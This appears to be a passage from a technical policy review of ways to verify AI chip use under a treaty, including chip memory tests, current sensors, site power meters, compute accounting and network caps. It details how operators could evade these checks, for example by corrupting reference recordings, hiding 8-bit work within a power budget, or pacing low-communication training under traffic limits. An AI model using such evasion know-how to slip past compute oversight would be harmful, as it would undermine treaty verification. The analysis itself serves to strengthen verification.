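1. The verifier fills a large part of the chip's memory with random data, which the operator can't compress.
2. After a random wait of up to two minutes, it sends the chip a fresh set of random numbers.
3. The chip combines those numbers with the stored data in a calculation that has to read the data in an unpredictable order.
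4. The verifier checks both the answer and the time it took.

If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for something else, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. The extra delay is roughly Δ*T* = *S* ÷ *B*, where *S* is the amount of data fetched and *B* is the speed of the connection. With 60 gigabytes on an H100, the extra delay was more than 350 milliseconds, which is obvious. When Monfared and colleagues ran a model with 72 billion weights on the same chip, part of the test data no longer fitted in memory and the chip answered noticeably more slowly.

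A standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the test leaves only a quarter of it for honest work. The test is therefore better for confirming an operator's claim that a chip is idle or lightly used than for monitoring a chip in full service. The operator could also solve the puzzle on a second chip of the same model. Monfared and colleagues accept this possibility, but it would be a problem for a verifier who suspected that the operator had undeclared chips.

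Rahman and Tajdari describe this work as a way to detect training on untrusted machines, which is more than the experiments show. The competing programs were language models running inference, and the tests measured how busy or how full the chip was. Training would presumably slow the answers too, but a verifier could not tell from the delay whether the chip was training or running inference. Monfared and colleagues do not give false-positive or false-negative rates, and they leave the choice of thresholds to future work. Their method requires less trust than the nine readings do but gives a much less specific answer.

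### More detailed measurements

A verifier could also collect far more detail than nine values a second. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses performance counters, which record how many operations a chip performs and how much data it loads from memory during each small step of a program. From these it works out limits on the size of the model that is running. The project's code repository (sept-usc, *Wave*) says the method can be used to confirm that a cloud service is running a model at least as large as it claims, or to detect a model above a permitted maximum even when the operator tries to make it look smaller. The tests covered an H100 and two gaming GPUs.

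Knowing a model's size would help a treaty inspector, since an operator might claim to be serving an approved model while running a larger one. But Wave examines inference and does not try to detect training. The profiling tool it depends on also adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, according to Rahman and Tajdari, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

No commercial service could run like that continuously, but a verifier might profile only short samples. The repository's tests for minimum size need just two generated tokens. If a verifier profiled one ten-thousandth of a service's work at the slowest of those speeds, total running time would rise by about half a percent. The operator would notice the slowdown as soon as profiling began, so the verifier would have to make sure the operator could not swap in a different model during the test.

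## Measuring a chip's electric current from outside

An operator who controls a server can forge the readings that its chips report. The current in a chip's power cable is harder to fake because it depends on what the chip is doing, and an inspector can measure it with a sensor that the operator does not control. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether such a sensor can confirm that a chip is doing only the work its operator has declared.

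Kimpson, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, clamped a Rogowski coil around the supply cable of an NVIDIA H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory. The coil picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, and a digitiser sampled its output about 200,000 times per second. The 23.4 hours of recordings cover idle periods, non-AI programs, and training and inference with a small language model of 168 million weights.

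### Learning only the permitted work

Gargiulo and Kulp used recordings from the same kind of coil and chip to train a classifier on labelled examples of permitted and prohibited work. They recorded 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, and the classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. It did worse on a new disguise that mixed light fine-tuning with decoy inference, catching between 48% and 88% of cases. Gargiulo and Kulp raised this to at least 98% by adding a rule that checks for a brief dip in power when the chip updates the weights.

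Kimpson instead used one-class detection, in which the detector learns only from recordings of permitted work and flags anything that doesn't resemble them. To fool this detector, an operator has to make training look like the particular jobs it declared, not just different from the examples of training that a classifier would have learned from.

The detector works in four steps:

1. It cuts the recording into five-second windows and describes each by 25 numbers. These capture how the current fluctuates but not how large it is.
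2. An algorithm called an isolation forest repeatedly divides the windows of permitted work at random. A window that is unlike the others ends up alone after only a few divisions, which gives it a high score.
3. Kimpson set the alarm threshold with permitted work from a different day, so that 5% of those windows would exceed it.
4. During continuous monitoring, a new window starts every second. The alarm goes off when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

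The permitted work was processing prompts, generating answers and idling. Kimpson then disguised training in five ways: alternating it with inference, running both at once on the same chip, changing the timing of the training steps in two ways, and lowering the chip's power limit. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows for each disguise, although it had not been trained on any of them.

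Kimpson also hid training episodes lasting five seconds to four minutes in a day of inference. The monitor detected all 188 that the recordings captured in full, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases the alarm was already on when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as detections because the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes.

A classifier trained on the same chip also found all 188 episodes, so the one-class detector's main advantage is that it needs no examples of training. The table shows the share of windows flagged by each of these detectors and by versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier that Kimpson rebuilt from their published recordings. The hidden training ran alongside inference without slowing either job, which was the hardest disguise to detect.

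| Detector | Learned from | Hidden training | Writing answers | Reading prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class | Permitted work only | 100% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Classifier, same chip | Permitted work, training, other disguises | 100% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp's, basic | Their undisguised recordings | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp's, hardened | Their disguised recordings too | 100% | 0% | 100% |

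The 0.6% and 4% figures for reading prompts are probably too low because they come from recordings the detectors were trained on. The last two rows show how badly a classifier can do on workloads unlike its training examples. The basic version missed the hidden training completely, and the hardened version classified all prompt reading as training.

A one-class alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while non-AI programs ran, and it flagged every window of a run that calculated weight updates but discarded them. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which prompts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation.

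### Alarms from 10,000 sensors

The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 sensors would raise about 27,000 alarms a day.

The false-alarm rate in a busy data centre could be very different. The test chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and wrote answers for only 28 minutes. The one alarm occurred while it was idle. With so little data on writing answers, Kimpson could only calculate an approximate upper limit of 6.3 false alarms per hour for that activity, or up to 1.5 million a day across 10,000 busy chips. The chip did no permitted prompt reading on the test day, so the false-alarm rate for prompt reading is unknown.

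A verifier wouldn't have to investigate every alarm, because a large training run would set off many sensors for a long time. Kimpson estimates that an idle chip spends at most 0.1% of its time in alarm, so at most about ten of 10,000 idle chips would be in alarm at any moment. The verifier could wait to respond until hundreds of chips were in alarm together. But if it ignored up to 100 alarms at a time, an operator could train on 100 H100s without triggering a response and reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in ten months.

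### Incomplete and corrupted references

The detector depends on reference recordings of permitted work, which inspectors make in advance. One part of these recordings is used to train the detector to recognize permitted work, and a separate part is used to set the threshold.

If inspectors leave a permitted job out of both parts, the detector raises alarms whenever the job runs. When Kimpson built a reference from answer writing alone, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time. Kimpson calls this a "loud" failure. The monitor is useless, but the inspectors can tell something is wrong.

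The detector can fail without warning if the operator trains a model while inspectors are recording the reference. The part of the reference that set the threshold had 340 windows, or about 28 minutes of recordings. Adding 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, made the detector miss every window of the hardest disguise. The threshold is the score that 5% of the windows exceed, so once 5% of them contain training, it rises to the level of training's scores. The higher threshold produces fewer alarms on permitted work, so the inspectors see nothing unusual.

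The detector can also miss training if the data it learns from contains some. After Kimpson added about four minutes of training to that data, or 7% of the total, the detector flagged no part of a separate run that fine-tuned a whole model.

An honest mistake can have the same effect. In one test, Kimpson included idle time when setting the threshold but not when fitting the detector. The unfamiliar idle windows scored so high that they pushed the threshold above the scores for training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

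Inspectors can test a monitor by running some training themselves. A test with ordinary training would have exposed the mistake with idle time, because that monitor flagged only 0.17% of such training. It would not have exposed the 90 seconds of corruption, because the detector still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training afterward and missed only disguised training. To catch that failure, inspectors would have to test with training that is disguised as permitted work as well as the operator could disguise it.

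### When permitted work changes every week

Monitoring a commercial data centre would be much harder than monitoring Kimpson's chip. A company may introduce a new model or new serving software every week, and each change could set off alarms on thousands of chips at once until inspectors had recorded the new workload.

One short recording would not be enough to make a reliable reference. In an exploratory check, references made from a few minutes of one run flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. If inspectors had to record on several days, weekly changes would leave the reference out of date for much of the week. Inspectors would then expect constant alarms, which the operator could use as cover for training. Each new recording would also give the operator another chance to corrupt the reference.

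Permitted training is an even bigger problem. DeepSeek moved some of its serving machines to research and training at night, and the draft treaty allows runs below 10²² FLOP without approval. A reference for such a site would have to include training, and the detector might then fail to distinguish a prohibited run from the permitted ones.

One-class detection therefore seems best suited to sites with a short, stable list of inference jobs. A company could try new software on a separate group of chips and install it elsewhere only after inspectors had recorded it, though this would slow its releases. Kimpson recorded the reference on the same chip that the detector later monitored, so it is unclear whether inspectors could reuse one chip's reference for the other 9,999.

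Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that classifying a chip's activity from outside measurements such as power would be "likely difficult" when the operator is a well-resourced state. They thought it might be feasible, especially if the verifier had temporary access to the operator's code and could collect correctly labelled examples. Kimpson's experiment makes this more plausible, because recordings of permitted work were enough to detect training without any examples of cheating. The main difficulty now is preventing the operator from interfering while those recordings are made.

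The experiment did not test the kind of adversary that worried Scher and Thiergart. None of the five disguises was tailored to the detector, and Kimpson did not try the mixture of light fine-tuning and inference that had most often evaded earlier classifiers. The margin was also small, with a threshold of 0.629 and a lowest score of 0.658 for the hardest disguise. A state that could test its disguises against the detector might well close that gap.

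### One meter for a whole site

Fitting a sensor to every chip would be a large job. Baker and colleagues note that measuring individual chips precisely may require redesigning the server to put a device between each chip and its power supply. Metering the whole building would be simpler.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a data centre's total load looks much like that of other industrial sites. But a meter that takes frequent readings could detect the rhythm of a large training run, in which power use dips whenever the chips exchange gradients, typically about once a second.

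In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in a simulation of a site's power supply. The pace of real training drifts, so they borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. With a meter that took at least two readings per second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

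The study also simulated eight ways to hide the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step hid it in most of the recordings. The most effective version hid it in 73% of the five-minute recordings, but a test that combined a full day of recordings still detected 87% of the runs. The same test falsely flagged three out of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. In a small training experiment, training with this disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

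The meter detects any regular cycle of about the right length, so permitted work can also set it off. Kimpson and colleagues mention servers that only read prompts, large batches of offline inference, and non-AI programs with a similar cycle. A climate simulation in which thousands of chips wait for one another could presumably cause a false alarm too. An operator could install batteries that smooth out the load before it reaches the meter, and might do so for an innocent reason, since rapid swings in power are a problem for the grid. All these results come from simulated data, and the model of inference has not been checked against real measurements.

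### Estimating the amount of work from energy

Kimpson's coil does not register steady current, so it can't measure how much energy a chip has used. Baker and colleagues propose measuring this with power meters as part of compute accounting, which compares the declared jobs with the chips' total work. They estimate the total number of operations *N* as

*N* = ∫ *P*(*t*) × *e*(*t*) d*t*,

where *P* is power in watts, or joules per second, and *e* is the number of operations the chip performs per joule. In other words, the verifier multiplies power by operations per joule at each moment and adds up the results.

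The power is easy to measure, but *e* depends on what the chip is doing. Suppose a chip with the speed of an H100 draws 700 watts for 30 days. It uses 1.8 × 10⁹ joules, or 504 kilowatt-hours. DeepSeek's published speeds imply that its chips reached about 35% of their theoretical 16-bit speed in training and about 14% when writing answers. If the chip drew the full 700 watts either way, the same energy would correspond to two different amounts of work:

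| Assumed work | Share of theoretical speed | FLOP per joule | Total over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 35% | 4.9 × 10¹¹ | 9.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Writing answers | 14% | 2.0 × 10¹¹ | 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

The meter reading alone is consistent with either row. Baker and colleagues say a verifier might only be able to infer a "menu of options" like this one, and the operator would then have to show the results of one option. An operator who claimed to be writing answers would have to produce genuine answers that took 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to generate.

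They point out that an operator with different kinds of server could exploit the menu. Suppose one server can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B in a month, and another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator gives each server the job it is better at and completes 200 units of each job. It then claims that each server did the job it is worse at, which accounts for only 100 units of each. The other 100 units of each remain secret. Baker and colleagues would prevent this by requiring operators to assign jobs to servers in a roughly efficient way.

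### Why utilisation matters

The share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful work is its utilisation. If a verifier assumes too low a figure, it will think that the declared work took longer than it did, and the operator can use the remaining time for something else. If the declared work appears to fill all the available time, the amount of extra work the operator can do is

hidden work = declared work × (actual utilisation ÷ assumed utilisation − 1).

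Suppose an operator has 10,000 H100s and declares 30 days of permitted work at 40% utilisation, a total of about 10²⁵ FLOP. If its engineers can reach 44%, they will finish in just over 27 days. In the remaining time, the chips could perform another 10²⁴ FLOP of undeclared work, enough to reach the draft treaty's limit. At 50% utilisation, the undeclared work could be 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Baker and colleagues suggest the verifier assume a high utilisation to be safe. But if it assumed 50% and an honest operator achieved only 40%, a fifth of the operator's chip time would appear to be missing. They suggest the verifier could help the operator improve its software, possibly for payment. It could also compare the chips' power patterns with those expected from the declared jobs, since a more efficient program might have a different pattern.

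Repeated calculations add another uncertainty. If developers repeat the whole forward pass during training to save memory, the chip performs 8 FLOP per weight per token instead of 6. Hardware utilisation is then a third higher than it would be if only unique operations were counted. A verifier who has estimated the total number of operations can't tell whether a quarter of them were repetition or secret work. Baker and colleagues would limit how much repetition an operator may claim, but they acknowledge that banning it would make training much less efficient. Inference is easier to check because it normally involves no such repetition.

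### How much a power meter can miss

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much the energy per operation varies on an NVIDIA A100, the predecessor of the H100. The most energy-intensive operations, in 32-bit arithmetic, used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive, in 8-bit arithmetic. Even within 16-bit arithmetic, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two, mostly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others.

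Researchers hid work from a power meter by exploiting the fact that a chip uses more energy to process some numbers than others. In the honest run, the chip performed a declared number of 16-bit operations on numbers that took a lot of energy. In the cheating run, it performed the same number of operations on numbers that took less, and used the energy it saved for secret 8-bit work. Both runs used the same total energy, but the secret work equaled up to 41% of the 16-bit work the chip could have done in that time.

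Kimpson and colleagues also calculated an upper bound of 116%. It can exceed 100% because the chip's peak speed is twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. The bound is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that everything the verifier cannot see simultaneously takes the value that most favours the cheater. But it also assumes that the operator cannot freely change the chip's clock speed, so the true figure could be higher.

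The bound would fall to 5.9% if the verifier could re-run the declared work, knew the chip's clock speed, and could assume that the secret work resembled real language-model computation on a chip that never went cold. But no method of reading the clock speed without trusting the operator is ready for use. If the verifier didn't know the clock speed, re-running the work would leave the bound at about 100%.

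Even 5.9% could be too much for a strict treaty. The calculation covers a single A100, and nobody has extended it to a whole site. If the same percentage applied to 10,000 H100s, an operator could hide about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days, or 1.5 times the draft treaty's limit for a training run.

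## Capping the network between groups of chips

A verifier could limit large-scale training by capping network speed between groups of chips, rather than using power readings to work out what the chips have done. Training a large model on thousands of chips requires fast links across the cluster, whereas copies of a model that serve different users exchange almost no data. The verifier could divide the cluster into small groups, leave the links inside each group at full speed, and slow the links between groups. With a low enough cap, large-scale training would take impractically long, but each group could still receive questions and send answers.

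### From the fixed set to the capped pod

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American think tank, proposed a version of this in 2024 called a "fixed set". The manufacturer would network a small number of chips tightly together and make it hard to connect them to any others, which would limit how many chips can work on one job. The proposal was meant to support US export controls, as was the same team's work on offline licensing, under which a chip stops working without an up-to-date digital licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives a detailed design for such licences, which would run in the chip's firmware.

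Scher and Thiergart adapted the fixed set to chips already in use. They would divide a data centre into "pods" of about 128 chips and install a physical switch on each pod's outside connection. One position lets the connection run at a normal speed, such as 400 gigabits per second, and the other limits it to about 1 megabit per second. Inspectors could check the switch's position with cameras and random visits, without access to any code, weights or data.

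They would also have to rule out hidden connections. Scher and Thiergart warn that 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone connection, might be enough for pods to train together. They suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

Because the cap is separate from the chips, the parties could lift it if they later agreed to allow large training runs. A state that abandoned the agreement could remove it just as easily. A fixed set built in at the factory would be harder to undo, but it would not limit the millions of chips already sold.

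Other researchers want to slow the chip itself. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for a chip that normally runs AI at full speed and slows down only when necessary. It notes that most proposals for enforcing rules in hardware are still policy ideas rather than designs a chip maker could build. A network cap needs much less new engineering.

### The traffic arithmetic

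Sarbakysh and Moskvin use DeepSeek-R1, with its 671 billion weights, to compare the traffic from training and inference. Suppose that each group of 72 chips holds a complete copy of the model. In ordinary training, every group sends out its gradients at each step and receives the average back. The amount of data in each direction is

671 × 10⁹ gradients × 2 bytes = 1.34 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.34 terabytes.

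If a step takes 10 seconds, this comes to 134 gigabytes per second each way. For inference, the group only has to exchange text with users:

72 chips × 10,000 tokens per second × 2 bytes = 1.44 megabytes per second.

By this calculation, training needs about 93,000 times as much capacity in each direction as inference. The result depends on several assumptions:

- **Every weight has a gradient to exchange.** R1 uses only 37 billion weights for any one token, but a training batch contains enough tokens to involve all of its experts.
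- **Each gradient takes up two bytes.** Storing gradients in one byte would halve the traffic.
- **The groups synchronise at every step, and a step takes 10 seconds.** Step times vary widely, and 100-second steps would reduce the traffic to 13 gigabytes per second.
- **Each chip handles 10,000 tokens per second.** This is near the top of the range that SemiAnalysis has measured. By DeepSeek's own figures, its chips read about 9,200 tokens per second or wrote about 1,850.
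- **Each token takes up two bytes.** This requires light compression, and excludes images and network overhead.
- **The group needs no other outside traffic to serve users.** This is the least secure assumption, because some production services constantly move working memory between groups.

Scher and Thiergart made a similar calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly with 128 H100s per copy of the model. Each copy would have to send 131 gigabytes per second. They estimated that 128 chips reading prompts would need 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less, but they extrapolated the 85-kilobyte figure from a system with 16 chips.

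Scher and Thiergart then accounted for low-communication training, in which copies work separately and synchronise rarely. If the copies synchronised a hundred times less often and compressed their updates a hundredfold, they would need only 13.1 megabytes per second. To slow even this kind of training by a factor of 100, Scher and Thiergart suggested a cap of 125 kilobytes (1 megabit) per second, which they describe as illustrative.

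They also considered a developer who spreads the layers of one very deep model over 128 pods. The pods would pass along intermediate values for each token instead of exchanging gradients for the whole model. If each token's values were 5,000 two-byte numbers, the cap would let through 12.5 tokens per second. Even with hundredfold compression, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training run.

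### The experiment on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin published the first experimental test of these estimates in July 2026. Scher supervised them in a research programme. They used two cloud servers with two A100s each, joined by a 100-gigabit link. A program on each server counted the data passing between them.

For training, they used a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a smaller mixture-of-experts model. The software divided the weights among all four chips, so the servers had to exchange weights and gradients at every step. Traffic averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second.

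Inference produced far less traffic. A language model with 70 billion weights, answering text questions on one server, produced about 10 kilobytes per second. An image generator peaked at around 700 kilobytes per second. Short videos produced less traffic than images because they took longer to generate, so the bursts of data were further apart.

Based on these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a limit of 1 megabyte per second, eight times as high as the one in Scher and Thiergart's example. Scher and Thiergart had worried that a cap might prevent image and video generation. The new limit allowed both, though image generation came close to the limit at only one request every two seconds. Twice as many requests would probably have exceeded it unless the service compressed its images more.

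The limit also can't simply carry over to a larger group. It worked for servers with two chips, but in the R1 example a group of 72 chips needs 1.44 megabytes per second for text alone. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would let an operator negotiate a higher threshold by showing that its inference needs one. This flexibility is necessary, but it also gives an operator a reason to exaggerate its needs.

### Low-communication training on the same chips

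Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested whether an operator could evade the monitor by training with DiLoCo, a method that needs little communication between servers. Each server trained its own copy of the 8-billion-weight model and synchronised with the other only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell about a hundredfold, from more than 10 terabytes to around 100 gigabytes.

The monitor still detected the training. Each synchronisation appeared as a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, at least 150 times the limit. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this a naive attempt, and the operator in their test made no effort to hide the spikes.

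An operator who knew the alarm rules could send the updates more slowly. The monitor also sets off an alarm after 2 gigabytes in an hour. At two bytes per weight, an update for this model is 16 gigabytes. Sending it at half a megabyte per second would take about nine hours and stay below both the speed and volume limits. The servers could keep training during the transfer, but their copies might drift too far apart for the combined model to learn well. The experiment did not test this.

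The monitor also took a reading only every 15 seconds, so an operator could time bursts to fall between readings, though the limit on volume would eventually catch them. A physical cap on the link's speed would avoid this weakness because it doesn't depend on detecting each burst.

### How tight the cap would have to be

A much looser cap might still prevent the training of very large models. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, by the verification technology company Lucid Computing, proposes a cap of 125 megabytes per second for each rack of 72 chips, which would leave enough bandwidth for services that process many images.

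Lucid Computing relies on the racks' limited memory as well as on the cap. Its example assumes that today's largest models have about 6 trillion weights and that an operator secretly wants to train one ten times larger. Training the larger model would take at least 480 terabytes of memory, and each rack has 13.5, so a single copy would have to span about 36 racks. Those racks would have to exchange intermediate values for every token over the capped links. A router would also assign each incoming request to a random rack, so one part of the model could not reliably send its results to the next.

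Lucid Computing estimates that these measures would slow the training at least 350-fold. It used an AI model to produce the estimate and has not yet built the system. The calculation implies that a rack has a peak speed of 720 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, but SemiAnalysis gives 5 petaflops per chip, or 360 for the rack. At the lower speed, ordinary training would take twice as long, and the slowdown would be about 175-fold. The slowdown could also fall to 25-fold if the operator chose which racks shared a router, so Lucid Computing wants auditors to reassign racks at random.

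The design offers much less protection against models that fit in one rack. The table shows how much each cap would slow the training of R1 if every group held a complete copy of the model and could transfer data while computing. The last column uses Scher and Thiergart's assumption that low-communication methods reduce traffic by a factor of 10,000.

| Cap in each direction | Basis for the cap | Slowdown, ordinary training | Slowdown, low-communication training |
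|---|---|---|---|
| 125 kB/s | Scher and Thiergart, 128 chips | 1.1 million-fold | 107-fold |
| 1 MB/s | Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2 chips | 134,000-fold | 13-fold |
| 1.44 MB/s | Text for 72 chips in the R1 example | 93,000-fold | 9-fold |
| 125 MB/s | Lucid Computing, 72 chips | 1,100-fold | None |

Any of these caps would stop ordinary training across groups. Low-communication training is much harder to stop, because a cap loose enough for a modern rack to serve text at full speed would slow it only about ninefold. At that rate, 10,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four weeks instead of three days. But the factor of 10,000 for low-communication training is a rough guess, because Scher and Thiergart multiplied two separate results, and the compression result came from fine-tuning, not from training a model from scratch.

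The verifier could limit training more tightly, while still letting chips answer prompts, by setting separate caps for incoming and outgoing data, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. Chips generate answers more slowly than they process prompts, but in training each group has to send as much data as it receives. At DeepSeek's generation speed, 72 chips would send only about 270 kilobytes of text per second. An outgoing cap at that level would make low-communication training about 50 times slower.

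### Who controls the cap

In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, the operator controls everything the verifier relies on. The monitoring program runs on the operator's servers, and an average developer could make it report false numbers. It covers only the main network connection and the links inside each server, so it would miss traffic on a second network card or the management network. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider the prototype useful for building confidence within one country but not ready for production.

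A software monitor would take little work to install, only a couple of person-weeks by Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate. Developers may also want to limit outgoing traffic themselves, since a slow connection makes it harder to steal a model's weights. Anthropic already does so for this reason.

Moving the cap into separate hardware would make it harder to falsify. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that in 2026 the engineering company Amodo built a prototype that uses data processing units (DPUs) to limit bandwidth at the tray level. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes DPUs as programmable network processors that sit between a server's network connection and its main processor. The prototype shows that engineers can build the cap from existing components, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin give no measurements of its performance or resistance to tampering.

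According to NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, a rack of 72 AI chips has 18 trays, or drawers, each with four AI chips, one DPU and four other network cards. The DPU handles management and storage, while the four cards carry traffic between AI chips in different racks. A cap on the DPU alone would therefore miss the gradients sent between racks, unless the installer removed the other cards or routed their traffic through the DPU. In the newer Vera Rubin racks, NVIDIA connects the DPU directly to these cards so that cloud companies can manage them from one place. This connection might also give a verifier a convenient place to set the cap.

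Both sides would still have to trust the device. Lucid Computing suggests that each side could make its own and install the two in series, so that the cap would hold if either one worked. Such a device is easier to build than a trusted AI chip because it only has to limit how much data passes through, and the data could stay encrypted.

### Loading a model

Operators have to load a model onto the chips before they can serve it, and loading it at a practical speed would exceed any strict cap. Scher and Thiergart calculate that Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days to load at 125 kilobytes per second. R1, at one byte per weight, would take nearly eight days at 1 megabyte per second. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment, loading a model pushed an otherwise permitted inference job above the limit.

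Scher and Thiergart would solve this by opening the fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A developer could also use these openings to synchronise a training run. Exchanging all the gradients for Llama 3.1 405B would take about 16 seconds at 400 gigabits per second. But at 6.2 seconds per step, each pod would train alone for almost 28,000 steps between openings. In the successful low-communication tests that Scher and Thiergart cite, training ran for at most 500 steps between synchronisations.

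Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which would confirm that they belong to a permitted model before passing them to the chips. Loading also moves data in only one direction, so the verifier could allow fast incoming traffic while keeping the outgoing connection slow. This would prevent the chips from quickly sending back an updated model.

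### Training that stays within a group

The cap has no effect on training that fits inside one group. In conventional training, each weight takes up about 16 bytes of memory, including its gradient and the running averages that the update rule uses, so a model of R1's size would need 10.7 terabytes. SemiAnalysis puts the combined memory of a 72-chip rack at 13.4 terabytes. That would leave little room for intermediate values, but a developer could recalculate some of them instead of storing them.

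Such a run would be slow because only 72 chips could work on it. At 40% of their 16-bit speed, they would need about 17 months to match the computation in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. They would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five months, and a pod of 128 H100s would reach it in seven and a half. A rack would take 44 years to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in Executive Order 14110. Caps are therefore better suited to a rule aimed at the largest runs than to the draft treaty, which already limits unmonitored groups to 16 H100-equivalents.

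A developer could also reduce the traffic by training only some of the weights. In LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning, the original weights stay fixed and the developer trains a small set of added ones. If the added weights amounted to 0.1% of R1's total, each synchronisation would involve 1.34 gigabytes, and synchronising every 10 seconds would need 134 megabytes per second. Synchronising every hundred steps would reduce this to 1.34 megabytes per second, slightly less than the text traffic in the original example.

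Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave LoRA and reinforcement learning to future work and warn that the cap may not work against them. Reinforcement learning is a particular concern because most of its computation can be inference, which a cap is designed to allow.

### Services that need fast links between groups

The experiment did not cover the large services that would make up much of the permitted work in a real data centre. Its 70-billion-weight language model fitted on one server, so the two servers never had to exchange data to answer a question. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that production services use many more chips and that their setup did not account for optimisations such as KV caching.

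DeepSeek's service would fail if the proposed caps applied between the servers that read prompts and those that write answers. The first group sends the second a KV cache of 70 kilobytes per token, which is 35,000 times as large as the text in the R1 example. DeepSeek's network transfers a typical cache in milliseconds, but the same transfer would take almost six minutes at 1 megabyte per second and about 47 minutes at 125 kilobytes per second.

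The total traffic is also close to training levels. If a DeepSeek server sends the cache for every token it reads, that comes to about 5.2 gigabytes per second, roughly twice the traffic of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's training runs. A prompt-reading group of four servers would send about 21 gigabytes per second. Training R1 would need only about six times as much in each direction, compared with 93,000 times as much when the group exchanges only text.

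A cap is still possible, but its boundary would have to enclose both stages. DeepSeek wrote answers on groups of 18 servers, and its published speeds imply that each group needed about 13 more servers to read prompts. A group that included both would contain about 31 servers, or 248 chips, almost twice the size of Scher and Thiergart's pods. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could train a model past the draft treaty's limit in about four months without sending any gradients outside the group.

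Newer racks may allow smaller groups. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* found that, at 125 tokens per second per user, each chip in a 72-chip rack delivered up to 4.4 times as many tokens as a B200 without the rack-wide network. Operators therefore have a commercial reason to keep a service inside one rack. But NVIDIA's *How to Recover Stranded GPU Capacity Under Strict Thermal and Power Constraints* advises operators to separate the two stages and maximise bandwidth so that they can treat a whole cluster as one resource. NVIDIA benefits from this advice because it sells the equipment for such networks, but a cap would still be costly for customers who follow it.

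The cap could also prevent servers from reusing cached results. If DeepSeek's cache were outside the capped group, its servers would have to process the cached tokens again, which would more than double the work of reading prompts. Lucid Computing's random router would have the same effect, because it could send each message in a conversation to a different rack, so each message would have to include the whole conversation so far.

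Lucid Computing would also require web searches, code execution and other tools to run outside the racks. It calls this the most burdensome requirement for developers but thinks most could adapt with modest changes to their software.

### Simulations and research under a cap

The cap would slow large scientific simulations much more than chatbots. For example, a weather model might give each chip a patch of 100 by 100 columns of air, so that a group of 72 chips covers an area of 800 by 900 columns. About 3,400 columns lie along the group's outer edge. If each column has 100 layers with ten eight-byte values per layer, the group has to send about 27 megabytes to its neighbours at every time step.

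At 1 megabyte per second, the exchange would take 27 seconds. If a step normally took a tenth of a second, the simulation would run about 270 times slower. Lucid Computing's looser cap would make it only two to three times slower, but that cap gives little protection against low-communication training.

Most scientific jobs, like those on Perlmutter, are small enough to run inside one group. They might still have trouble saving their results, since a terabyte of output would take almost 12 days to leave the group at 1 megabyte per second. An operator could put storage inside the group or send the files through a server that the verifier trusts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test simulations. A machine like JUPITER would need a full-speed network whenever it ran a large simulation, so inspectors would have to check those jobs in another way.

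AI research would also need exceptions, since someone would have to lift the cap for any experiment that spanned several groups. This could help a verifier, because a log of the switches, unlike an inventory of the servers, would record which groups had fast outside connections and for how long. Inspectors could then focus on those groups and hours.

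## Training spread over small or distant clusters

Like a network cap, rules that apply only to large, tightly networked clusters are based on the assumption that training a big model requires fast links. Executive Order 14110 counted only machines in a single data centre with fast links between them, and the draft treaty leaves groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. If a developer could train one model on many small groups of chips joined by ordinary internet connections, it might not have to declare any of them.

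Standard training methods are impractical across small or distant clusters because they synchronise at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimates that training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size this way over the internet would take 5,000 years. Newer methods synchronise far less often.

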